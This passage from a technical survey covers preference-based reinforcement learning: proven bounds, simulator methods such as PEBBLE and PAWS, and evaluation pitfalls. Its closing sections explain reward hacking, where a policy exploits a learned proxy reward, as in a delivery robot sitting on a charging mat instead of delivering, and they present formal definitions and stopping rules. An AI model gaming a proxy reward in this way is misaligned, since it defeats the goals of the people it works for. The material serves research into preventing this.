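That experiment used the other algorithm in the paper, Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS). A physical robot cannot jump to an arbitrary state, so PEPS has to get it there first. For each state in turn, PEPS assigns an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that state, and a standard reinforcement learning method learns how to get there. When the robot arrives, it tries one of the two competing actions and then follows the best continuation found so far. After the robot has arrived twice, the judge compares the two continuations.

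One version of PEPS stops each contest at a preset accuracy and keeps the count at 16 million comparisons. The other uses every visit, which raises the count to 80 million but is supposed to save steps. It cuts the leading term of the bound from 320 billion steps to 1.6 billion. However, both bounds also contain the term S⁴AH³/ε, which comes to 32 trillion steps in this example. Xu and colleagues compare only the leading terms, which is fair when ε is tiny, but at an error of 0.1 the other term is so much larger that the saving is negligible. A robot taking one step per second would need a million years, although that figure probably reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the task.

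### Larger state spaces

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are too large to be useful for a robot that sees through a camera. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) extended the theory to general classes of functions. Its algorithm fits the transitions and the preferences by least-squares regression and finds which other models remain plausible. It uses these models to build a set of policies that are probably all close to the best, then runs the two whose comparison would be most informative. The paper proves an upper limit on regret and, for the linear case, a lower limit that shows the upper one is reasonably tight.

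Finding that pair is difficult. With four actions and 100 states, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or more than 10⁶⁰. Ordinary planning avoids listing them because a return is a sum of rewards, which a planner can maximise one step at a time. The uncertainty about a pair of policies is not such a sum. Wu and Sun (2023) conclude in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that this algorithm and several others with similar guarantees are intractable even when the states fit in a small table.

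### Fewer questions for people

Many early algorithms also made the person wait. They ran two policies, asked a question, updated their estimates and ran two more. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated exploring from asking. Their algorithm, REGIME, has four stages:

1. Explore without any human feedback, learn a model of the transitions, and choose pairs of policies whose behaviour differs in ways that the pairs chosen so far do not cover. Run each pair once.
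2. Ask people to label all the pairs of runs, in parallel if convenient.
3. Fit a reward to the labels by maximum likelihood.
4. Find the best policy for the fitted reward.

Because the first stage ignores rewards, the same runs can serve for another person with different wishes.

The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For the delivery robot these might be deliveries made, steps taken and parcels wetted, so d = 3. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm needs κ²d²/ε² labels, where κ measures how hard it is to infer a difference in returns from the answers, so the number of labels does not depend on the number of states. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) needed a label for every pair of runs, or (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² labels. With 100 states (S), four actions (A), three features, an error (ε) of 0.1 and returns between 0 and 1, the earlier formula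 gives about 12 million labels and the newer one about 23,000. The robot still has to make about 12 million pairs of runs, but most of them do not need a label.

Those figures are useful for comparing the two formulas but not for planning a budget, because they omit several factors, including the length of a run raised to the fifth power in the full theorem for REGIME. The saving also depends on having a short list of features. If the builder does not know which features matter and gives every state-action pair its own weight, d is 400 and the formula gives over 400 million labels.

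The label count also contains κ², where κ is 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R) under the Bradley-Terry model and R is the largest possible difference in return. For R = 1, κ is 5.1, but for R = 20 it is 485 million. When one run is better by 20, the model predicts one wrong answer in 485 million, so almost any record of answers would look the same whether the difference was 20 or 19. Dividing all the rewards by 20 would not help, because the person's error rate fixes the scale of the rewards.

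As a remedy, Zhan and colleagues propose asking people to compare two actions in the same state. R is then the most that a single action can lose if the agent behaves perfectly afterwards. If that is 2, κ falls to 9.5. However, people must know how a perfect agent would continue, which the regret model of preferences also requires.

REGIME removes most of the questions but keeps the search over pairs of policies, so in general nobody can run it exactly as written.

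### Randomised exploration

Wu and Sun avoided the search by returning to random guesses, this time with a finite-time proof. Their main algorithm fits a reward to the answers so far, then adds random noise to both the reward and the estimates of future value, with more noise where there is less data. The noisy reward is still a sum over steps, so an ordinary planner can maximise the result step by step. The noise sometimes makes an unexplored route look attractive, so the robot tries it.

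Wu and Sun's algorithm compares a run of the new policy with a run of the policy from the previous round. Many practical systems draw both runs from the current policy, but Wu and Sun warn that as this policy becomes more predictable, the two runs become nearly identical and comparing them provides little information. Their algorithm also requests a comparison only if randomly drawn rewards differ on the pair by more than a threshold.

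The threshold sets a trade-off between regret and the number of questions. Over T rounds, the builder can have regret of order T^(1−β) with T^(2β) questions, for any β up to 1/2. Ignoring all other factors, a million questions over a million rounds give a regret of about 1,000, and a thousand questions give about 32,000. An existing lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on T in the worst case.

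Wu and Sun describe their algorithm as the first for this problem to combine sublinear worst-case regret with polynomial running time. The regret bound can still be very large. The theorem assumes that both transitions and rewards are linear in d features, and a table of 100 states and four actions has d = 400. For runs of H = 20 steps, one term of the bound, d^8.5 × H^5.5, then exceeds 10²⁹. Wu and Sun accept that the dependence on d and H may be loose. They also extend the approach to non-linear models, but the algorithm must then sample from a probability distribution over models, a step that practitioners can usually only approximate.

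Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' 2025 algorithm drops the assumption about transitions. It still requires rewards to be linear in known features and the judge to follow the Bradley-Terry model. After on the order of κd³/ε² rounds, it outputs a policy within ε of the best. REGIME's bound has an extra factor of κ but one fewer factor of d, so the newer bound is better when answers are nearly error-free and worse when there are many features.

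A refined version reduces the burden on the people answering. It collects runs in batches, whose number grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and selects the pairs in each batch that are expected to add most information. Its guarantee covers regret. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested each of three variants ten times on balancing a pole on a simulated cart, with a scripted teacher. All three came close to an agent trained on the true reward, and the variant that selected its questions performed best while asking far fewer. This is therefore another task that is easier than the worst case covered by the bound, where no such saving is possible.

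The theorem assumes a reinforcement learning subroutine with guaranteed accuracy, which exists for small tabular problems and linear models. The experiment instead used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method for training neural networks that often works well but has no such guarantee in this setting. The experiment therefore shows that the design works on one simple task, but not whether the error bound applies to the system tested.

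### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Often a developer has only a fixed set of past comparisons and cannot collect more. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) analyses this case with an algorithm called FREEHAND. The algorithm first finds the reward that makes the recorded answers most likely, then forms a confidence set of all rewards that explain the answers almost as well. It scores each policy by the reward in that set least favourable to it, an approach called pessimism, and picks the policy with the best score.

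Suppose the file contains many dry and wet deliveries and a few over a roof terrace. The data place the dry route between 1.6 and 2.4 above the wet one. The terrace route is best estimated at 3 above the wet one, but the confidence set allows anything from 5 below to 10 above. An algorithm that used the best estimate would send the robot over the terrace. FREEHAND compares the worst cases, 1.6 and −5, and chooses the dry route.

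Each score in this example is relative to the wet route because comparisons reveal only differences. FREEHAND also needs a reference, and Zhan and colleagues recommend using the behaviour that produced one of the two runs in each recorded pair. The learned policy is then, with high probability, at least as good as that behaviour, apart from a small error if the builder has to estimate the behaviour's average score from the recorded runs.

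FREEHAND needs on the order of C²κ²/ε² comparisons, multiplied by a term for the size of the class of possible rewards, to come within ε of a better target policy. That class must contain the true reward. C measures coverage by comparing how wrong a candidate reward can be about the target policy's lead over the reference with how wrong it is on the recorded pairs. The file has to cover only the target policy, but in the worst case it must cover the target's complete runs. C² can then be as large as the ratio between how often the target produces a run and how often the file contains it. If the logged robot made the right choice half the time at each of 20 steps, the ratio is 2 for single actions but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the complete perfect run.

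Zhan and colleagues prove that covering single actions is not always enough, even with unlimited comparisons. For example, suppose both corridors lead to the same junction, where the robot chooses the front or back door. Half the recorded runs combine the dry corridor with the back door, and the other half combine the wet corridor with the front door, so each action appears in half the runs. People are indifferent between these two routes. The dry corridor and the front door could each be better than the alternative by 2, or each worse by 2, and the two routes' totals would match either way. The dry corridor followed by the front door could therefore be the best route or the worst, and no number of these comparisons would be enough to determine which.

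Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that this difficulty disappears if both runs in each pair come independently from one behaviour policy that chooses actions based only on the current state. A robot that picked its corridor and then its door at random would produce all four combinations, and comparisons between them would separate the two explanations. The data then only need to cover single actions, and the number of comparisons needed grows as H⁴C/ε², where C is now the ratio for single actions. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1 per step, so an error of 10% of the scale over 20 steps is ε = 2. With C = 2, the formula gives 80,000 comparisons, not counting logarithmic factors and a factor for the preference model that may be large. This result is consistent with the lower bound because the lower bound allows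 the two runs in a pair to come from different sources.

Ren and Xie also measure how much harder learning is when the learner sees only one judgement per run. If each run carries a noisy score for its total reward, the learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs in the worst case, compared with a lower bound of H³/ε² when it observes rewards at every step. If a run instead counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number of scored runs needed for some tasks doubles with each extra step.

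FREEHAND's guarantee applies to a calculation that nobody can carry out on a realistic problem. The algorithm must find the best policy among all those that can depend on a run's whole history, and for each one it must find the worst reward in the confidence set. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally hard in general. They suggest turning the confidence set into a penalty, so that a program can adjust the policy and the reward together in small steps. This is practical, but the theorem assumes an exact solution, and such a program may not get close to one.

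Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, avoids comparing whole policies by alternating between a pessimistic evaluation of the current policy and a small shift towards the actions that scored well. The proof still assumes that each evaluation finds the exact minimum over all candidate rewards and value functions, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks. APPO and PVO, which come later, have both proofs and benchmark results.

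### Which results still stand

In this table, C is the coverage measure that each theorem uses. The bounds omit logarithms and constants, and some omit other factors. The theorems also scale rewards differently, so a smaller formula does not always mean fewer comparisons.

| Method and year | Main assumptions | Proven bound | Can a computer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling posterior sampling, 2019 | Small table of states; chance of winning linear in return | Regret approaches S√(2AT log A) | Yes, for few states |
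| PPS, 2020 | Small table; simulator; better policies win more often, with strong transitivity | H²SA/ε² comparisons | Yes, for few states |
| PEPS, 2020 | As PPS, without the simulator | H²SA/ε² comparisons, but far more steps | Yes, for few states |
| *Human-in-the-loop*, 2022 | True transitions and preferences lie in known function classes | Limit on regret | No, even for small tables |
| Wu and Sun's linear method, 2023 | Rewards and transitions linear in known features | Regret T^(1−β) with T^(2β) questions | Yes, in polynomial time |
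| REGIME, 2024 | Bradley-Terry; rewards linear in known features | κ²d²/ε² labels | No, because of the search over policy pairs |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' method, 2025 | Bradley-Terry; linear rewards; a guaranteed reinforcement learning subroutine | κd³/ε² rounds | Yes, if the subroutine exists |
| FREEHAND, 2023 | Fixed data that cover the target policy; reward class contains the truth | C²κ²/ε² comparisons, times a term for the reward class | No, except in an approximate form |
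| OPAC for preferences, 2026 | Fixed data from one behaviour policy; Bradley-Terry; suitable reward and value classes | H⁴C/ε² comparisons, times a factor for the preference model | Only if each evaluation step can be solved exactly |

Finite-time results have replaced the 2019 theorem, although the most practical of the newer algorithms still uses its idea of acting on random guesses. The 2025 method is the natural starting point for a builder who can still ask questions and knows the relevant features. The 2020 results remain useful when nobody can list the features or justify assuming the Bradley-Terry curve, since they need neither. However, they require strong transitivity, which Zhan and colleagues point out is itself a demanding assumption.

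For data that has already been collected, the bound to use depends on where the pairs came from. If a single policy produced both runs in every pair, the 2026 result gives a much better bound. Many datasets instead mix runs from several policies or pair a robot's run with a person's demonstration. These require the 2023 analysis, which uses a stricter definition of coverage.

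## Learning from comparisons in simulators

The algorithms with proofs need a small table of states, a known list of features, or a calculation too large for any computer. Most people who build preference-based agents instead use neural networks for the reward and the policy, train them in a simulator and measure the result. Their agents learn to walk, open doors and play video games from a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons. However, the shortcuts that make this possible violate assumptions that the proofs rely on.

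### The loop with neural networks

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the system that most later ones follow. One network chooses actions, and others predict the reward for an observation and an action. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
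2. The program cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from this behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The program refits the predicted reward to all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

The fit penalises each answer by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model rates clip A above clip B by 10 and the person clicks B by accident, the penalty is 10, and reducing it may distort the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. The model then gives every answer a probability of at least 5%, so the penalty for an accidental click is at most 3.

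The neural reward removes the need for hand-coded features. Earlier systems of this type assumed that the reward was linear in such features, as REGIME's proof does. FREEHAND's proof allows more general rewards, but it assumes that the network can represent a real person's reward, which nobody can check, and that the search is exact, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

The choice of questions is also a heuristic. Christiano and colleagues train three reward networks on different resamples of the answers, draw ten times as many pairs as they need, and ask about the pairs on which the networks disagree most. Provable algorithms choose questions using a set of rewards or models that contains the true one with high probability, so their questions eventually rule out the wrong candidates that matter. Three networks trained on similar answers may agree and all be wrong, in which case the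 method has no basis for choosing the pairs that would reveal the error. Christiano and colleagues call their method a "crude approximation" and found that it did worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random.

They tested the system on eight robotics tasks in a physics simulator, some involving robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. With 700 labels, it nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks. With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, it did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the learned reward was higher for behaviour that usually comes before success. The worst-case bounds require far more comparisons, in the millions, but they also have to cover much harder problems.

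Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the human answers, after reading one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds per pair. Human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted labels to equally useful, depending on the task. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked better than scripted ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

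Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels per game, the agents learned a lot in most games, but usually a little less than with as many scripted labels. In Enduro, a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent beat one trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the scripted results average three runs for games and five for robots.

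Christiano and colleagues changed the original robotics tasks in ways that would be easy to miss when copying the design. The original tasks ended early if the robot fell over, so an agent could learn to stay upright without any feedback. They made every run the same length and replaced the early endings with a penalty in the hidden reward. Equal lengths also make it harmless for the reward to be off by the same amount at every step. They also removed a penalty for large joint forces, which a person watching a video cannot see.

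Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training did not work well. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward network had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the policy then moved into behaviour that nobody had judged.

### What the simulators measure

Two collections of simulated tasks appear in most later papers. The DeepMind Control Suite includes walking and running tasks for simple bodies, such as a two-legged Walker and a four-legged Quadruped. Its score is the return under a reward function that the designers wrote. In Meta-World, a robot arm does tasks such as pressing a button, opening a door, or sweeping an object into a hole. Its designers also wrote reward functions, but researchers usually report the success rate, which is the share of test runs in which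 the arm meets the designers' criterion for completing the task.

A policy can earn more reward on a task yet succeed at it less often. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) lists results for policies saved at different stages of training. When closing a sliding window, one policy had an average return of 669 and succeeded 48% of the time, while a slightly later one had a return of 906 but succeeded only 14% of the time. A scripted teacher that judges by reward would tend to favour the later policy, even though it closes the window less often.

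Researchers often divide the return of an agent that learns from comparisons by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A normalised return of 1 means that the two agents earn the same return. Both may still fall short of the best possible policy, so this measure cannot establish a value of epsilon.

### Reusing old experience

The 2017 system used on-policy algorithms, which learn from data generated by the current policy and then discard it. This wastes simulator time but avoids learning from outdated rewards. Suppose the delivery robot steps in a puddle early in training, before the reward network has learned about water, and the network assigns the step a reward of −1. After training on more answers, the network would assign the same step −6, but an algorithm that reuses stored rewards would still be learning from the −1.

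*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solves this by relabelling every stored step with a new reward whenever it refits the reward model. It can then use soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that learns from old experience many times.

Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the reward stays fixed, but PEBBLE reuses data while its reward estimate changes. Dueling posterior sampling also changes its reward estimate after each answer, but it computes the best policy for the new estimate before it acts again, whereas PEBBLE only takes further training steps. Relabelling corrects the stored rewards at once, but the network that estimates future value was trained on the old rewards and needs more training to adjust.

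PEBBLE's other addition comes before the first question. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person learns little from comparing two clips of twitching. The system therefore begins with 10,000 steps of unsupervised pre-training, in which the robot earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

artificial reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour in memory)

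REGIME also explores before collecting any comparisons, but it continues until a measure of coverage is good enough to support its theorem, while PEBBLE stops after a set number of steps. PEBBLE measures novelty by the distance between states, which may have little to do with what people care about. For example, people may care about a puddle that changes only one number in the robot's description of its surroundings.

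On three walking and running tasks, with ten runs per setting, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher matched SAC trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 system, built on the on-policy algorithm PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with as many as 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six Meta-World tasks. When Lee and colleagues tested the additions separately on Quadruped, relabelling improved performance significantly and pre-training improved it further.

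In this study, only the authors gave human feedback. They used 50 answers to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, while Christiano and colleagues, who also gave the feedback themselves, had used 900. They also found a fault in the benchmark, which gives Walker the maximum score even when it walks on only one leg. With 200 human answers, Walker learned to use both. A scripted teacher that based its answers on the benchmark's reward would not have penalised the one-legged walk, so a high score with such a teacher does not show that people would approve of the behaviour.

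### Teachers that make mistakes

Both systems had mostly been tested with scripted teachers that never made an error. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a benchmark with six scripted teachers:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with more true reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula |
| Mistake | Answers as Oracle does, then flips 10% of the answers |
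| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither segment earns enough |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

These teachers can differ greatly. The walking tasks use segments of 50 steps, and the Myopic teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten. The Skip and Equal teachers use a threshold equal to a tenth of the current policy's average total reward per segment, so they become more demanding as the agent improves.

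Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the PPO version of the 2017 system on Walker, Quadruped and two Meta-World tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into, running each combination ten times. Both algorithms did fairly well with teachers that gave only correct answers, ties or refusals. On Quadruped, ties and refusals helped more than a verdict on every pair. Performance was often poor with the Stoc and Mistake teachers, which can give wrong answers. The paper shows the size of the drop in graphs for each task but gives no overall number.

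The algorithms did better with Oracle than with Stoc, even though Stoc follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as most of the proofs require, and Oracle breaks it by never making an error. A judge's errors carry information in theory, but a learner needs many answers to use it. When answers are few, a wrong one mostly pushes the learned reward in the wrong direction.

PPS overcomes errors by repeating the same duel many times. PEBBLE instead samples new pairs and relies on the network to average out errors across similar clips. This saves labels if the network treats the right clips as similar, but no theorem guarantees that it does. Lee and colleagues tried a standard remedy, label smoothing, which trains the network as if each answer were 95% certain. It helped only marginally in a test on Walker with the Mistake teacher.

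They also compared ways of choosing questions. On Quadruped, asking about the pairs the model was least certain about worked best, even though the Equal teacher declared more ties on those pairs. Choosing pairs spread out across the recorded states did no better than choosing at random. Many theorems rely on coverage of the behaviour of good policies, and spreading questions evenly over states is a poor substitute for that.

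These tests also differ from real use in the number of questions. The settings for PEBBLE allow up to 2,000 questions on the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the Meta-World tasks. At four seconds each, 20,000 answers would take a person 22 hours without a break. When PEBBLE's designers acted as teachers, they gave 50 to 200 answers.

B-Pref's designers acknowledge its limits. The benchmark gives the teacher one fault at a time, and they do not suggest that any single fault matches a real person. The tasks provide exact joint positions and frequent rewards, so they do not test learning from camera images or from rare successes. B-Pref also does not test whether a learned reward still works after the environment changes, where the theory of ambiguous rewards predicts the most trouble.

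Real mistakes are probably not random either. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) wrote scripted teachers whose errors depend on what the clips show. For example, one confuses clips that look alike, and another makes errors related to how much force the joints use. They tested RIME, a method designed to detect and discard wrong labels, with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong. These errors significantly reduced its performance in some settings. Methods with no filter, including PEBBLE, did better than RIME in most settings.

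A likely reason is that a filter has to recognise wrong answers by their disagreement with the rest. If a judge of delivery runs misclicks now and then, the errors stand out against many correct answers about similar runs. But if the judge cannot see small puddles on the video, all the answers about them are wrong in the same way, and the network learns them as a preference. Some errors that follow a pattern are still easier to handle than random ones. On Walker, RIME performed better with errors related to joint forces than with the same share of random errors.

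### Newer methods

A comparison does not show which steps made the difference, but most systems use the reward network to assign a value to every step and train the policy on those values. PAWS avoids this by evaluating whole segments throughout.

PAWS works from a fixed set of recordings and answers, without the online loop. It first trains an advantage function A, which estimates how good each action is relative to the alternatives, so that its sum over a segment predicts the answers. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, but gives every action in a segment τ the weight

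w(τ) = exp(A(τ)/λ).

With λ = 1, a segment with an advantage of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of 0. A smaller λ makes the policy concentrate on fewer segments. To set λ, the builder chooses an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which measures how many segments effectively influence the policy. For two segments with weights 7.4 and 1, it is about 1.3. Taranovic and colleagues fixed the effective sample size at 10% of the data for Meta-World and 30% for walking and running.

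PAWS keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour but, unlike FREEHAND, does not add pessimism where data are thin. The margin it allows does not depend on how uncertain the advantages are. The best margin varied with the number of comparisons. With 500, the 10% setting worked best, but with 50, a much larger share of the data gave better results.

Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten Meta-World tasks and four walking and running tasks, with ten runs each. The labels came from a program that favoured the actions a well-trained policy would take. With 500 comparisons per task, PAWS succeeded in 78% of Meta-World runs on average. The best competing method reached 74%, and behaviour cloning, which imitates the recordings, reached 57%. When they switched PAWS to step-by-step weights, its success rate fell to between 63% and 67%, depending on the type of network.

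The recordings suited this kind of method. A quarter of them came from a policy that succeeded about 95% of the time on average, so the concentrability coefficient for that policy was at most 4. Each policy was also consistently good or bad within a segment. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that weighting whole segments would work less well if good and bad actions were mixed within a segment.

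They also asked ten people who were not authors to make 50 comparisons each on two tasks. Each training run used one person's answers. The better version of PAWS opened the door in 86% of test runs, against 77% for the best competitor. On Button Press it led by 57% to 55%, which was not statistically significant. With 50 scripted labels, the scores had been up to 70% for the door and 82% for the button. But behaviour cloning also did better on the door and worse on the button than before, so something besides the source of the labels had probably changed.

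In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid asking any questions about a new task. They start with human answers about related tasks and train a network to compress the difference between two segments into a short list of numbers, so that similar preferences end up close together whichever task they came from. On the new task, their method compresses pairs of the robot's own segments in the same way and matches them to the old pairs with optimal transport, a technique for finding correspondences between two sets. Each new pair takes its label from the old pairs it matches best. The method gives a label less weight when the matches disagree or the new pair looks unlike anything in the old data. The rest of the training uses PEBBLE.

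Students and staff with some experience of robot manipulation gave 100 answers for each source task, and most tests used two or three source tasks. Wang and colleagues tested PrefO2O on five Meta-World tasks, two tasks from another arm simulator called Robosuite, and Walker, with five runs each. It matched or beat agents that learned from the new task's true reward, or from labels based on it. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to PrefO2O beginning with a trained reward network, while those agents start from scratch. When the answers came from tasks with a different robot, results fell by 5 to 15 percentage points.

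The proofs for learning from comparisons don't cover borrowed labels, because they assume that the answers come from a judge of the task at hand. PrefO2O assumes that people want similar things from similar tasks, such as a direct approach and smooth movement. This may often be true of moving objects with a robot arm. But a delivery robot trained on answers from dry buildings would have no examples showing that wet parcels are bad. Wang and colleagues accept that preferences about something absent from every source task remain an open problem.

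Other recent work still relies heavily on scripted answers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a reason to each comparison so that the network can learn what the judge based the choice on, but its Meta-World experiment generates the answers from the benchmark's reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), which trains a transformer to learn new tasks from examples, also uses only synthetic preferences. On Meta-World it did better than a method given the full reward. By contrast, *PrefMoE* (2026), which combines several reward networks to handle inconsistent annotators, uses crowdsourced labels for its walking and maze tasks.

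| Work and setting | Number of labels | Who answered | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robotics with human labels | 700 | Contractors, with an author on two tasks | 1 |
| PEBBLE, walking and running | 400 to 1,400 | Scripted teacher | 10 |
| PAWS, main tests | 50 or 500 | Scripted teacher | 10 |
| PAWS, two further tests | 50 per person | Ten people | 10 |
| PrefO2O | 100 per source task, none for the new task | Students and staff | 5 |
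| *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Meta-World | 2,000 for each of three training tasks | Scripted teacher | 3 |

### How failure shows in the results

Repeated runs of the same program can produce very different results, because the networks start from random numbers and the robot explores at random. With 50 labels on Meta-World's drawer-opening task, one version of PAWS succeeded 40% of the time on average, with a reported margin of plus or minus 12 points. That margin is for the average of ten runs, which implies that individual runs typically differed from the average by about 19 points. A builder who trains one robot could easily get 20% or 60%. Christiano and colleagues also found that training on learned rewards was less stable than training on the true reward, even where the average results were similar.

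Averages over tasks can hide failures too. With 50 labels, both versions of PAWS beat behaviour cloning, which simply copies the recordings, by about 51% to 46% on average. But on opening a drawer, pulling a lever and inserting a peg, using the preferences gave worse results than behaviour cloning in both versions.

Some of the reported success also depends on information that a real builder would not have. Taranovic and colleagues tested each policy repeatedly during training, with 25 trials per test, and reported the highest average over eight neighbouring tests. If a policy's real success rate were 50% throughout, an average over 200 trials would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of 20 separate averages would be around 57% by luck alone. All the methods in the comparison had this advantage, though perhaps not equally, since the researchers tested PAWS every 250 updates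 and the others every 5,000. Someone training a robot for a task without a success detector could not pick the best point in training this way.

Tuning raises the same problem on a larger scale. B-Pref tuned every algorithm's settings separately for each task. The agent never saw the true reward, but the people adjusting its learning rate could see the resulting scores. Wang and colleagues avoided some of this problem by using the same settings in all their experiments.

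A builder can tune the reward network without a hidden score by setting aside some of the person's answers. Christiano and colleagues adjusted theirs so that its error on these held-out answers was between 1.1 and 1.5 times its error on the training answers. This guards against memorising the answers but does not test the policy. For the backflip, which has no benchmark score, they kept the settings from their earlier experiments and judged the result by watching it.

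## Optimising a policy against a learned reward

Held-out answers concern the same kind of behaviour as the training answers, so a reward network can predict them well and still be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged. Training a policy on the learned reward tends to produce such unjudged behaviour.

### How a small average error becomes a large one

Suppose the delivery robot has a charging mat, where the true reward is 0 per step. The learned reward is 1 per step on the mat and correct everywhere else. Steps on the mat make up 1% of the data, so the average error is 0.01. But for a policy that stays on the mat, the learned reward is off by 1 at every step. Over 20 steps, this policy has a learned return of 20, compared with 3 for a dry delivery, so a good optimiser will select it and the robot will deliver nothing.

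The average error under a new policy is at most the average error in the data times the concentrability coefficient, which measures coverage. The mat policy visits the mat 100 times as often as it appears in the data, so the coefficient is 100 and the policy's average error is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the learned reward were instead 1 too low on the mat, the robot would avoid the mat, usually with little loss. Optimisation therefore tends to find states where the learned reward is too high.

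Many systems subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, often the one that produced the comparisons. The usual penalty is a weight β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the best policy under this penalty is an exponentially reweighted version of the reference:

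π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

If the reference policy chooses the mat 1% of the time, and the mat scores 1 more than every other option, the new policy chooses it 2.7% of the time when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the penalty is too weak to limit the damage much, and the new policy chooses the mat 99.6% of the time.

Scoring each step separately, which Taranovic and colleagues avoid, creates a similar mismatch within a single run. A five-step segment with a total reward of 5 could earn 1 at every step, or 5 at one step and 0 at the others. Both ways of dividing the reward predict the same answers, but a policy trained on the second will seek out that one step.

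### Reward hacking

Researchers call a reward that stands in for the true one a proxy, whether a person wrote it or an algorithm learned it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of how a proxy can mislead. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected return under two reward functions. The two are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

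J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and true rewards are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

Their example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together |
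| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone |

The safe cases in this table are safe only if the robot never acts at random. In the first row, a robot that cleans all the rooms with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing has an expected true return of 1.2 and an expected proxy return of 0.8. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both, so the random policy is better than cleaning the attic under the true reward but worse under the proxy.

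Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The result also holds for only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies. The theorem therefore rules out a simplified proxy that can be improved by any route without risk of lowering the true reward. But any finite set of policies allows some unhackable proxy that neither treats all policies as equal nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

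This standard is very strict. Even a tiny loss of true return counts as hacking, and a harmful policy counts even if no training run would ever find it. Neither this condition nor epsilon-value alignment implies the other. Skalse and colleagues accept that hackability does not mean hacking will occur. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

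In practice, the true return often rises at first and falls later, while the proxy return keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds this pattern in many environments and derives a rule for when to stop training. The rule treats reward functions as vectors and requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It stops training before the return declines for any reward within that angle. This prevents a decline in true return but can give up further gains, because the return would still have improved for most rewards within the angle.

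### A bound that depends on familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less demanding definition. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A learned reward that generalises well to new data from the reference policy is an r-correlated proxy.

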